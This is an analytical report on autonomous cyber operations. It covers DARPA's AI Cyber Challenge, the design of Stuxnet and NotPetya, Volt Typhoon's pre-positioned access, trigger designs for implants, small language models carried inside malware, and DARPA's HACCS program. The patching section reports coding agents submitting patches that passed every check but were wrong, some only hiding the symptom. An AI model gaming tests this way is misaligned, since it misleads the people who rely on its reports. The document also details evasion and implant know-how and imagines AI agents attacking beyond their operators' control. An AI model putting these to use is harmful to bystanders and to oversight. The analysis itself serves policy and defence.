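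The systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put total spending in the final at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models, or about $152 for each successful task.

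The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 when it announced the results in August 2025. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java code but none of the six in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws, of which the systems had patched 12.

To see what the language models had added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same software under good laboratory conditions. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contest's systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Many of these appear only when a program receives a valid but unusual file, such as a PDF containing a particular form. Random changes almost never produce such a file, but a language model can read the code, work out the format and write a small script to generate one. The models had considerable help, since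 15 of the 22 flaws were in challenges that identified which code had just changed. They did worse at flaws that required exact calculation, such as encrypting data correctly.

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, scored 392.8 points. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4 and Theori third with 210.7. Atlantis won largely because it kept running. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but one stopped after the third of the final's seven phases and the other after the fourth. Another system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for finding flaws but got little credit for patches because the software that submitted them had a bug.

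Most of these faults were ordinary, and an operator could have noticed them and perhaps fixed them the same day. Standard techniques could find about half of the planted flaws, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system applying them reliably would have finished in the top three. Nine years after Mayhem stalled, keeping a system running for days without people was still harder than finding many of the flaws.

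### Wrong patches that pass the tests

A patch can stop a program from crashing without repairing it. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, a proof of each planted flaw and asked it for patches. In 20 of 53 cases, its patch passed every automatic check, but two experts who read it found it was wrong. A simpler agent built for security work failed the same way in 26 of 57 cases. Some patches hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of turns instead of correcting the mistake that caused it. Another made an image library draw the wrong colors along edges, which the project's own tests did not detect. Both agents used a model from February 2025. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the automatic checks would still miss the ones they made.

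In the final, about 84 percent of the patches from Atlantis and 79 percent from Trail of Bits were correct, compared with only 32 percent from Theori and 23 percent from a team called Fuzzing Brain. The most accurate systems tested a patch against several inputs that triggered the flaw, fuzzed the repaired program for a few minutes, or had a language model review the result.

The 2025 contest penalized wrong patches much less than the 2016 contest did. The organizers multiplied a system's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6 percent of its points. A patch that failed tests of whether the program still worked did not count as inaccurate, because the organizers reasoned that a developer's own tests would catch it. These rules were a reasonable way to encourage research, and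 the penalty still kept Theori out of second place. But they depend on somebody testing each patch before installing it. An army that let a system install its own patches would suffer the consequences of every mistake that got through.

### What happened to the systems

All seven teams released their systems as open-source software, but few outsiders could use them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that each system depended on cloud infrastructure that the organizers shut down after the final. Atlantis needed more than 20 cloud machines. Chin and colleagues built a common platform that runs such systems on local computers, moved Atlantis to it, and used it to find ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Georgia Tech, where the platform originated, is developing it with the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation.

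DARPA offered the teams further prizes for work on important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been much slower to adopt the technology. Theori has signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some of the others trusted their own security staff, some did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and some could not get permission.

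General AI models have also caught up. When Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding flaws, a researcher at Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". The former contestants also say their systems are much cheaper to run, though some of these contestants sell competing services.

AI has made bugs easier to find, which has created a new problem for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Chin and colleagues report that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed them. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google was sending them reports of valid bugs without patches. A system that proves a flaw exists and supplies a patch saves maintainers much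 of this work, but someone still has to decide whether the patch is correct.

### Repairing software without people

Both contests show that software can find and repair flaws for hours or days without help, but they give much less reason to let it install the repairs without approval. Writing a patch in an average of 45 minutes is very fast, but a system that starts work when an attack begins will usually finish too late to stop a worm like Slammer or an intruder with an average breakout time. Such a system is most useful before an attack, while the flaw is still unknown or unpatched, and in those weeks a person has time to check its work. If flaws remain open for ten months on average, a one-day review adds about 0.3 percent to the delay.

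The argument for skipping human review of a patch is stronger once attackers are using the flaw, because each hour of delay may allow more break-ins. But defenders can often disconnect the affected program while someone reads the patch. Automatic installation makes the most sense for a program that defenders cannot switch off but can quickly restore to its earlier version.

Nobody attacked the patches in the 2025 final, so it did not test how well they hold up against an opponent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests let systems attack one another's patches, as the 2016 rules did, though teams in 2016 did less of this than the rules permitted. Shellphish avoided running its main analysis on rivals' patched programs, which could contain code designed to crash or clog its tools, and it knew of no team that did otherwise. It also considered patching a program only when a rival was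 exploiting it, which would have been the best strategy, but gave up the idea because its system could not reliably tell when that was happening, a judgment that a defender on a military network has to make constantly.

In both contests, it was also true that no one depended on the software the systems patched. The programs of 2016 had no users, and in 2025 the systems submitted their patches to organizers, who checked them by hand after the contest. A supply network is different because other systems read its data and people act on the results. If a patch subtly changes how a server calculates fuel deliveries, the server may keep running and pass all its tests while trucks go to the wrong depots. Operators of critical infrastructure often struggle to test patches on their customized equipment, and much military equipment poses the same problem. Before letting a system patch such machines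 unattended, a commander would need to test it on copies of them, with the connected systems running too.

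## Stuxnet and NotPetya: attacks that ran without their operators

The systems in DARPA's contests worked alone only on machines the organizers had set up for them. By then, at least one state had released software that acted alone in other people's networks. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm written to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial equipment who spent three years working out what the worm did, recalled in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that American officials later boasted about the operation to The New York Times.

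Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Industrial controllers, which are small computers with no screen or keyboard, run the valves and motors. Engineers program the controllers from Windows computers that often are not connected to the internet, so the attackers could not count on reaching their software when it was time to act. According to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis of the code by the security company Symantec, they put everything the sabotage needed into the worm itself.

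### How Stuxnet found its target

The oldest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues reported in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it spread only through infected project files, where engineers keep their controllers' settings. A version from 2009 could also copy itself across local networks and onto USB drives. Langner suspects that the attackers had by then lost their direct route to the people who worked on the machines at the Natanz plant. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. In Langner's account, the worm reached Natanz through contractors, who carried infected laptops and USB drives past the guards.

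When an infected computer had internet access, the worm reported to a command-and-control server, and the operators could send it new code. Even without internet access, copies on the same network compared version numbers, and the newer copy replaced the older one. Project files could also carry updates, so a change the operators made on one connected computer could eventually reach a computer that was never online.

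When the 2009 version reached a computer used for programming controllers, it looked for one model of controller connected to at least 33 devices that regulate motor speed, from either of two manufacturers, one in Finland and one in Tehran. It installed code on the controller only if it found this equipment. The code monitored whether the motors were running in the range of speeds the attackers expected. Before it did anything else, it had to count about 1.1 million readings, at no more than 60 a minute, and then wait another two hours. Symantec calculated that the count took almost 13 days.

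### How much damage to do, and what plant staff saw

The 2007 version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Before it began, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then replayed in a loop to the control room so that neither staff nor automatic alarms would have detected a problem. The code monitored the condition of the centrifuges and stopped before the damage became catastrophic. Langner concluded that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, so that Iran's engineers would blame their own machines. If hundreds of centrifuges had broken at once, the engineers would soon have found the cause.

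The 2009 version changed the rotors' speed instead. About once a month, it either ran them a third too fast for 15 minutes or slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up. While it worked, it suspended the plant's own control program instead of replaying old readings, so any display of rotor speeds would have stayed at the last normal value. Langner thought experienced staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

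These rules settled in advance what an operator with a live connection would have decided during the attack: whether this was the right plant, when to start and how much damage was enough. Langner argued that the attackers must have tested the rules on a working copy of the plant's equipment with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond differently.

But the rules depended on what the attackers knew when they wrote them. Almost any change in the plant's setup would have made the pressure attack useless, and Iran did change the number of centrifuges in each group. After most such changes, the program would have done nothing. At worst, it would have crashed and Iran's engineers would have noticed.

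It is unclear how well the attack worked. No public count exists of the controllers Stuxnet infected, and Langner acknowledged that something else could have caused the problems international inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009. He estimated that the worm delayed Iran's nuclear program by two years.

### How it spread and was found

Stuxnet's developers had tried to limit its spread. Unlike Slammer, it did not send itself to random internet addresses. The copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, and an infected computer stopped copying the worm to new drives after 21 days. The developers also set the worm to stop infecting computers on June 24, 2012.

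By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran, and had seen infected machines contact the worm's servers from internet addresses in more than 155 countries. The count left out infected machines that could not reach those servers.

The limit of three computers per drive did little to limit the total. If each infected computer passed the worm to one new drive, and each drive passed it to three computers, the tenth generation alone would have 3^10 computers, or about 59,000. The worm could also spread far despite being restricted to local networks, because contractors who worked at Natanz had other clients, and companies connect distant offices through the internet as if they were in one building.

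In Langner's account, Stuxnet worked as written, and laptops and USB drives carried it abroad. He rejected the popular story that it escaped from Natanz because of a programming error, since an infected controller held only the sabotage code and could not have passed the worm to an engineer's laptop. Stuxnet's developers probably expected it to spread, because they had programmed each copy to report where it was.

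Even the attackers could not have predicted how far a given version of Stuxnet would spread. They released one version in March 2010 and a nearly identical one in April, and both entered the same organization. The March version accounted for 69 percent of the infections Symantec traced. Symantec suggested that this version may have started in a department with weaker security, or that the samples it had recovered were unrepresentative.

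A small Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, reported Stuxnet on June 17, 2010. Someone had submitted the earlier version to a public virus-scanning site in 2007, but no antivirus company had understood it. The later version could spread without help because it used several previously unknown flaws in Windows and carried stolen certificates to pass as legitimate software, but these features also made it much easier to recognize as unusual.

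In August 2010 Iran cut the connections to the worm's servers, and the operators lost their remaining control. Langner argued that they could never have called off the attack anyway. They could have stopped infecting new controllers, but nothing in the worm could remove the sabotage code from a controller that already had it.

### NotPetya

NotPetya began to spread in Ukraine on June 27, 2017, during the country's war with Russia. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) found a back door in three of the program's updates, released on April 14, May 15 and June 22.

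Talos, a security company's research group, reconstructed the day of the attack with M.E.Doc's help. At about 9:12 UTC, someone using an administrator's stolen password began redirecting traffic from M.E.Doc's update server to a machine the attackers controlled. The attackers delivered the malware through M.E.Doc until the redirection stopped at about 12:31, and Talos saw no newly infected organizations afterwards. That evening, someone wiped the attackers' machine.

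Inside each organization, NotPetya spread from computer to computer without further instructions. Merck, an American drug company, said the malware infected about 10,000 of its machines within 90 seconds, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*. If it started on one machine, the number of infected machines doubled about every seven seconds, slightly faster than with Slammer. It reached 20,000 machines within five minutes, according to Stibbe's *Reliance on war exclusion clause after cyberattack fails*, and eventually more than 40,000.

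Infected computers displayed a demand for $300 to unlock the files, but this was a disguise. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the makers had not designed the encryption to be reversed, so victims could not recover their data by paying, according to Help Net Security's *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack*.

The Danish shipping company Maersk described its losses more openly than most victims. Its ships sailed normally, but its port terminals could not load or unload them. Chief executive Soren Skou told investors that the affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, though the company's Los Angeles terminal was closed from June 27 to July 1. Staff worked with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes, and business took two weeks to return to normal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017).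 Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers, Fortune (2018) reported. The company first put the cost at $200 million to $300 million, including lost business, improvised operations and rebuilding its systems. Its annual report raised the low end of that range to $250 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*.

NotPetya also disrupted medical care. Heritage Valley, which runs two hospitals in Pennsylvania, lost its surgery, cardiology and radiology systems for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020).

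The usual figure for NotPetya's worldwide damage is up to $10 billion, though CyberScoop attributes it only to "estimates". The figure is plausible. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, and Maersk lost up to $300 million. Maersk's chief executive at the time, Søren Skou, said that the attack hit about 7,000 companies, so the remaining $8.3 billion would average about $1.2 million each. ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If both figures were right, the rest of the world would have lost only $2 billion, and Merck and Maersk alone account for most of that. The 80 percent may therefore be closer to Ukraine's share of infected machines than to its share of the financial losses.

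The British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of them of developing parts of the malware. No court has tested the charges. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that NotPetya had infected Russian computers too. This is weak evidence of innocence, because a worm that does not check whose computer it is on can easily reach its makers' own country. New Jersey Courts' *Merck & Co., Inc. et al. vs. ACE* lists Russia among at least 64 countries NotPetya reached.

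It is less clear whether the attackers meant to harm companies abroad. ESET's *New TeleBots backdoor* (2018) calls the damage to large corporations "most probably" unintended. But Cisco Talos concluded that the targets were Ukraine and the organizations that chose to do business there, which would include many of the same companies. The code fits both explanations because nothing in it distinguished Ukrainian targets from foreign companies.

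### Four differences in design

| | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Target check | Specific equipment, running in an expected way for almost two weeks | None known in the worm itself |
| Limit on spread | Local networks, project files and USB drives, with a cap for each drive | Internal networks only, as far as analysts could tell |
| End date | June 24, 2012, for new infections | None known |
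| Recall | Updates possible until August 2010; no way to clear infected controllers | None, except a switch on each machine |

Stuxnet did less collateral damage than NotPetya mainly because it checked for its target before acting. It reached about 100,000 computers, but its sabotage code had nothing to act on in almost all of them. Their owners still had to remove it, which took time and money, but they did not lose their data. NotPetya had no such check and damaged any Windows computer it could get into.

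The makers of NotPetya could have been more selective. Every organization in Ukraine has an official identification number, and the back door in M.E.Doc collected these numbers. ESET pointed out that the attackers could therefore tell exactly which organization was using each infected copy. They could have used the numbers to choose who received the malware, but the worm did not check them once it was moving through a network. Writing such a check would have been far easier than learning the layout of a uranium plant, as Stuxnet's makers did.

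Stuxnet and NotPetya were designed to spread in more similar ways than their results suggest. NACSA (2017), Malaysia's cyber security agency, noted that NotPetya searched the victim's internal network and did not appear to search the internet. But the internal network of a company like Merck or Maersk covers much of the world. Their designers limited both worms by type of connection, which was a poor substitute for limiting them by owner or country.

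Stuxnet's end date stopped new infections, but by Langner's account nothing would have stopped the code already on a controller. Symantec found that this code could read the controller's clock, so its makers could probably have given it an expiry date as well. NotPetya did its damage so quickly that an end date would hardly have mattered unless it fell within minutes of release.

Neither group of operators could call back the malware it had released. When the M.E.Doc redirection ended, NotPetya stopped reaching new organizations by that route, but the copies already inside company networks kept running. EC-Council (2017), which trains security staff, listed a "local kill switch" among NotPetya's features. A local switch protects only the machine on which someone sets it, so it helped defenders who knew about it in time but gave the attackers no way to stop the attack.

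### Whether fixed rules are safer

Neither worm used AI. People delegated decisions to each one through rules they had written beforehand. Once the software was running, nobody approved the slowing of a particular rotor or the encryption of a particular hospital's records. Stuxnet's makers delegated only a narrow class of actions, while NotPetya was left to destroy nearly anything it could reach.

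One argument for fixed rules is that people can inspect them. A lawyer who read Stuxnet's target check before its release could have asked which other plants ran 33 such frequency converters at the same speeds. Engineers could have run the code on a copy of the plant and expected the same behavior at Natanz. Anyone reading NotPetya's code could have seen just as easily that it had no target check, so inspection helps only if the people who approve the attack care about the results.

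Inspection is also difficult. Langner's team had Stuxnet's code in 2010 and at first believed that its two attacks ran at the same time. They then thought that the simpler attack had come first, and learned only years later that the order was the reverse. Stuxnet's developers, who had their own plans and notes, would have understood the program much better. But inspecting software reveals much less about which machines it will reach than about what it will do on a given machine. Even with a perfect reading of the code, the developers could not have learned which contractor would take a laptop to a cement plant.

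The opposite argument is that fixed rules are dangerous because they cannot respond to anything their designers did not foresee. NotPetya fits this description. A human operator who found surgery schedules on a server might have stopped, but the worm had no instruction that could make it stop. Stuxnet's rules were just as rigid, yet it usually did nothing when its surroundings differed from what its designers expected. This was mostly because it acted only when specific conditions were met, whereas NotPetya acted by default.

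Even with a cautious default, Stuxnet would have attacked any other plant that matched the description. Its rules also covered only what the code could measure. If Iran and the United States had signed an agreement in 2011 and Washington had wanted the sabotage to end, the attack would have continued because the motors would still have been running at the expected speeds. Implants held in reserve for a future war have the same problem if their owners set them to act without a further order.

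If a destructive weapon must work out of contact with its operators, narrow fixed rules that default to doing nothing are therefore safer for bystanders. But such rules often cause the attacker's mission to fail, which is why a commander might want software that can make its own decisions.

### What judgment on the spot would change

An AI agent in Stuxnet's place could have read the engineers' documents, noticed that Iran had rearranged its centrifuges and worked out a new way to damage them. An agent in NotPetya's place could have recognized a hospital from the files on its servers and left it alone. Whether an agent used this ability to cause damage or to avoid it would depend largely on its operators' instructions. NotPetya's operators left out a simple check of identification numbers, so they probably would not have told an agent to spare hospitals.

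Stuxnet's pressure attack would have failed harmlessly when the plant's layout no longer matched the attack plan, but an agent like this, with orders to succeed, would look for another route. That route might run through equipment its commanders had never considered, such as the plant's power supply, which might also serve a town.

Its mistakes would also be harder to predict. Reviewers can list the conditions under which Stuxnet would act. They can test an agent on thousands of sample networks, but its decisions depend on everything it reads, including false documents that defenders may have planted. If an agent wrongly identified one machine in 1,000 as its target, it would make 100 such mistakes across the 100,000 computers that Symantec counted. These mistakes might be concentrated in certain kinds of systems, because copies of the same model tend to misread them in the same way.

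The size and computing needs of AI models are also a practical obstacle. The main file that Stuxnet put on USB drives was about 500 kilobytes. A language model capable of planning an intrusion is many thousands of times larger and needs far more computing power than a typical engineering laptop has. An agent can avoid this by calling a model on a remote server, but its operators could then use the same connection to supervise or stop it. If the target is isolated from outside networks, as at Natanz, attackers must for now choose between fixed rules and a much weaker model. Small models are improving, so this limit may not last.

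An attacker could combine the two approaches. Fixed rules, enforced by code that the agent cannot change, could determine which machines it may affect and until when. The agent could then use its judgment only to hold back, for example if a machine that passed the equipment check turned out to control a hospital's generators. Defenders could exploit this by making a military server look like a hospital's, but if the trick worked, the mission would fail and no bystander would be harmed. These limits would make the agent safer but less effective, since it could not adapt its plan to a plant that had changed.

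In the imagined case of a 2011 agreement, even a very capable agent cut off inside Natanz would not have learned that its government had changed its mind, so its judgment would not have helped. An expiry date on the sabotage code would have limited how long the attack could continue after the agreement, and people would have had to make a new decision to extend the date.

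## Volt Typhoon and implants placed before a war

A state that wants to damage an enemy's networks on the first day of a war has to break into them beforehand. Gaining and keeping access in peacetime for possible use in a later conflict is called pre-positioning. The best-known suspected case involves Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that, according to the United States and its allies, works for the Chinese state.

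### What Volt Typhoon reached

Volt Typhoon began breaking into organizations on Guam and the US mainland in mid-2021, according to Bamber and Shelley (2026) in *Major Cyber Incident*. Guam is an American island in the western Pacific with major military bases. In May 2023 Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published in February 2024, reported that American agencies had high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical infrastructure. Most of the victims the agencies had confirmed were in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. Some were small organizations that served larger ones or important places.

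The agencies found signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. If so, the first break-ins happened in early 2019 or before, more than two years earlier than Bamber and Shelley's date. Most of the compromises were in office networks, not in the systems that run pumps and switches. In one confirmed case, though, the intruders had reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

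Volt Typhoon's hackers were hard to detect because they rarely installed malware. They logged in with stolen passwords and used the administrative tools already on the machines, so their commands looked like an employee's. In some cases they may have avoided using a stolen account outside its owner's working hours. They also deleted selected log entries. Once they had the passwords, they did very little except return for new ones. Stolen passwords stop working when employees change them, so intruders have to keep renewing their access. The hackers probably copied one victim's database of account passwords from three servers over four years.

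The agencies inferred the group's purpose partly from its inactivity, because a spy would normally have taken more data. Later evidence weakens this inference. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) quotes Mike Horka of Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, as saying that the group also copied documents about military operations and that its aim was probably both spying and pre-positioning. Scoop News Group reported that federal officials were still unsure in 2025 how much disruption the group intended.

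### China's denial, and the position in 2025 and 2026

China denies any part in Volt Typhoon. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged the attacks at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024 and linked them to American support for Taiwan. But the remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. A spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the story "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025).

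In September 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated an earlier claim that Volt Typhoon was an international ransomware gang, and that American agencies and security companies had framed China to win larger budgets. The security company Trellix rejected a Chinese government report that made this case, according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*. The claim is hard to believe, because ransomware gangs reveal themselves to their victims to demand payment, and these intruders stayed hidden for years. China also accuses the NSA of pre-positioning in the center that keeps China's official time, and says Washington has never responded (Feng 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*).

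Volt Typhoon was still getting into American networks after American officials thought they had the problem under control. *Silent Train* (2026), by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, describes how the company's researchers tracked the group's new network of relays from November 2023 and warned hundreds of victims, including satellite operators, defense contractors and water utilities. The targets clustered in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have bases and supply networks that American forces would need in a Pacific war. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds Energy Department facilities to the list. The group had been using the relays for about 20 months when Kristina Walter of the NSA said in July 2025 of its campaign to stay quietly in American networks that "they really failed", The Record reported. She may have been right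 about the intrusions the agencies had found.

### How a war can cut the link

Volt Typhoon's operators have logged in with stolen passwords and typed their commands by hand, sometimes adjusting and repeating them. They therefore need a working connection to each victim, and they put great effort into hiding it. They reach a target through a chain of hijacked home routers and other devices, which they use once and discard. Horka told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, that they can build a new chain in under two minutes and that their sessions last about four hours on average.

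This works against a defender who blocks one relay, as American authorities did with thousands of routers around the turn of 2024. It fails if the victim has disconnected its network, which many utilities would consider in a war. A government can also cut connections to foreign networks, as Iran did with Stuxnet's servers in 2010. Undersea cables and satellites can fail, and the attacker's own bombs may cut power to the victim's computers.

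Even a working link is risky to use, because each contact may reveal the intruder. If the chance of discovery is 1 in 500 per contact, the chance that defenders find the implant within five years is 41 percent with weekly contact, 11 percent with monthly contact and 1 percent with yearly contact. An attacker who wants an implant to survive until a war will therefore contact it rarely. But an implant that receives instructions once a year can keep following an old order for most of a year after its owners change their minds.

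### Four ways to start the attack

An implant can wait for a signal before it acts, which leaves the decision with the attacking government until the last moment. If the link breaks, the implant does nothing, so the victim is unharmed and the mission fails.

The attacker can avoid that failure by setting the time of the cyberattack in advance. The implant then needs no link, and the cyberattack can coincide with a missile strike or a landing. But wars seldom go to schedule, and if the attacker postpones the landing and cannot reach the implant, the implant will still attack at the original time.

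The attacker can also set the implant to act on a local condition, such as three weeks without contact or a switch to emergency settings, but a broken cable or a training exercise could set it off too. A utility that disconnects its network in a crisis shuts out live operators such as Volt Typhoon's, but doing so would trigger an implant that reacts to lost contact. The utility usually can't tell which of the two it has.

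Finally, an AI agent on the victim's machine could read what it finds there and judge whether its orders still apply. It could weigh many clues, so a single broken cable might not mislead it. But, like the imagined agent cut off inside Natanz, it might never learn that its government had changed its mind.

In this hypothetical case, a war begins on day 1, the link to the implants fails on day 3, and the two governments sign a ceasefire on day 20. Nobody can reach the implants until day 40.

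| Trigger | Before the ceasefire | After the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| A signal | Attacks only if the signal came by day 3 | Does nothing |
| A set time, day 25 | Does nothing | Attacks on day 25 |
| 21 days without contact | Does nothing | Attacks on day 24 |
| Local judgment | Attacks if it concludes that its orders apply | Holds back if it finds news of the ceasefire and accepts it; otherwise may attack |

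The attacking government may have signed the ceasefire in good faith and sent a stop order to every implant on day 20. But the order does not arrive, and within a week two of the implants attack. The victim sees enemy software destroying its systems and cannot easily tell whether the other government broke the ceasefire deliberately or the implants were following orders given before it. If the victim retaliates, the war may start again.

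An expiry date would prevent this. If the authority to attack lapsed on day 14 unless the operators renewed it, neither implant would have acted. The drawback for the attacker is that its implants would be useless for the last six days of the war.

A government can also stop an implant it cannot reach by telling the victim where it is, much as armies hand over maps of minefields. Doing so gives up the access and probably reveals some of the methods used to gain it. A government that has denied the intrusion for years would also have to admit to it, at a time when the two sides have little trust in each other.

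### Industroyer2's schedule and target list

Russian hackers scheduled malware to attack Ukraine's power grid at a set time on April 8, 2022, six weeks after the full-scale invasion began. They meant to cut power to a region by sending commands to equipment in high-voltage substations. *Industroyer2* (2022), by the security company ESET, attributes the attack with high confidence to Sandworm, the military hacking group behind NotPetya.

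The attackers had built the program, Industroyer2, on March 23. It contained the addresses of eight devices, and to change that list they would have had to build a new version. A predecessor, which caused a blackout in Kyiv in 2016, kept such settings in a separate file. The start time was not in the program. At 15:02 UTC on the day of the attack, an operator scheduled the program on the infected computer to run at 16:10. A second program was due to wipe the same machine at 16:20 to remove the evidence.

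The attackers thus fixed the targets 16 days ahead but the start time only 68 minutes ahead. A person with a working connection made the last decision and probably had about an hour to reverse it. The attackers seem to have used the schedule to coordinate several destructive programs rather than because they expected to lose their connection, since wipers on other machines at the company were due to start at 14:58. Even so, if the company had cut its internet connection at 15:30, Industroyer2 would still have started at 16:10, because everything it needed was already inside the network. But if the company had given the eight devices new addresses after March 23, the program would have used the old ones and failed to reach them.

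The intruders had broken in by February, according to the Ukrainian response team's account in Security Affairs, and the team stopped the attack with help from ESET and Microsoft. MITRE ATT&CK (2023), a public catalogue of attack methods, records that defenders found the program before the intruders deployed it and that it had no impact, but ESET reported that it was already on a machine inside the company, with its start time set.

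### Running a model inside the victim's network

An implant that makes its own decisions needs a language model, and capable models have been so large that malware had to query them on a remote server. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) points out that the company running the model can revoke the attacker's credentials, and that defenders can watch for traffic to the company's well-known addresses. The malware would also be unable to use the model if it lost its connection during a war.

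Researchers have built prototypes that avoid the connection by running a small model locally. The one in *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) ran on ordinary hardware without a cloud service or operator. It could read the results of its actions, choose the next action and change its plan, but it completed only 10.9 percent of the tasks it attempted. It succeeded when the answer was one step away from what it had just observed and consistently failed when it had to recover from an error. It also got stuck in loops, which defenders could easily have seen in the machine's records.

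The paper argues that one success in ten is plenty for software that costs almost nothing to run on thousands of machines. That is true for a criminal, who can rob any victim the software manages to breach, but a commander usually has one particular target, such as a substation. If the same rate applied there, the attack would fail about nine times in ten, and a failure that defenders noticed could expose access that took years to build.

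An implant that carries its own language model needs only modest computing resources. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) examines models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, carried inside malware for use in networks with no outside contact. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the largest would take up about 3 gigabytes, and compression can bring that below 1 gigabyte. An office computer can hold a model of this size, but a typical industrial controller can't, so the model would have to run on a computer nearby.

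By late 2026 an intruder may not need to bring a model, because some browsers and Windows computers come with small ones. *Living off the Local Model* reports that one of these carried out a multi-step operation by itself. For an agent that must work without a connection, model size is therefore becoming less of an obstacle than weak reasoning.

An AI model that controls an implant may find it easier to decide whether a war is over than to break into a server, because it can infer from a message reporting a ceasefire that it should not attack. But defenders who suspect an implant have a strong reason to plant such a message, whether or not it is true. If the model's makers tell it to believe these messages, anyone can stop the attack with a forged email, but if they tell it to distrust them, it may attack after a real ceasefire despite having read proof of it.

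## HACCS: DARPA's plan for agents that enter neutral networks

Volt Typhoon reached its targets through home routers whose owners probably didn't know others were using them. A botnet is a large group of hijacked devices that its operators can hide behind or use to flood a victim with traffic. In July 2017 DARPA presented a plan to take such devices away from attackers by breaking into them as well. Under the program, Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS), contractors would build software agents that could enter neutral, or "gray", networks in large numbers, find the hostile software and disable it, with nobody guiding each agent.

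DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), a solicitation for bids from companies and universities, gives the reasons. Most hijacked devices are in neutral networks, so better security on the Pentagon's own networks would not be enough, and existing ways of removing infections took too long. DARPA therefore wanted a method that would work even if the devices' owners did not know about the infection and took no part in removing it. This went well beyond an earlier program, described in DARPA's *Active Cyber Defense*. That program's tools were for confronting intruders in real time inside networks that the Pentagon controls, where it can repair its own mistakes.

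Speed was part of the case for automation, because attackers often use a botnet in short bursts. But the program manager's briefing for bidders, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (Keromytis, 2017), cited an estimate that 99.9 percent of the flaws attackers exploited had been public for more than a year. That usually leaves time for people to plan a clean-up. The number of devices is a better argument. At five minutes each, approving entry to every device in a botnet of one million would take about 83,000 hours, or some 40 years of full-time work for one person.

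### From the first scan to the agent's exit

Contractors would first search internet traffic for the signals that control a botnet. They would then "fingerprint" each infected network, identifying the devices it contains and the software versions they run. They could infer from the versions which known flaws were unpatched.

Other contractors were to extend the cyber reasoning systems of the Cyber Grand Challenge so that software could turn a published description of one of those flaws into a working exploit. Keromytis told bidders to use only known flaws. This kept DARPA from hoarding secret ones, but the agents could enter only where an owner had not installed a patch.

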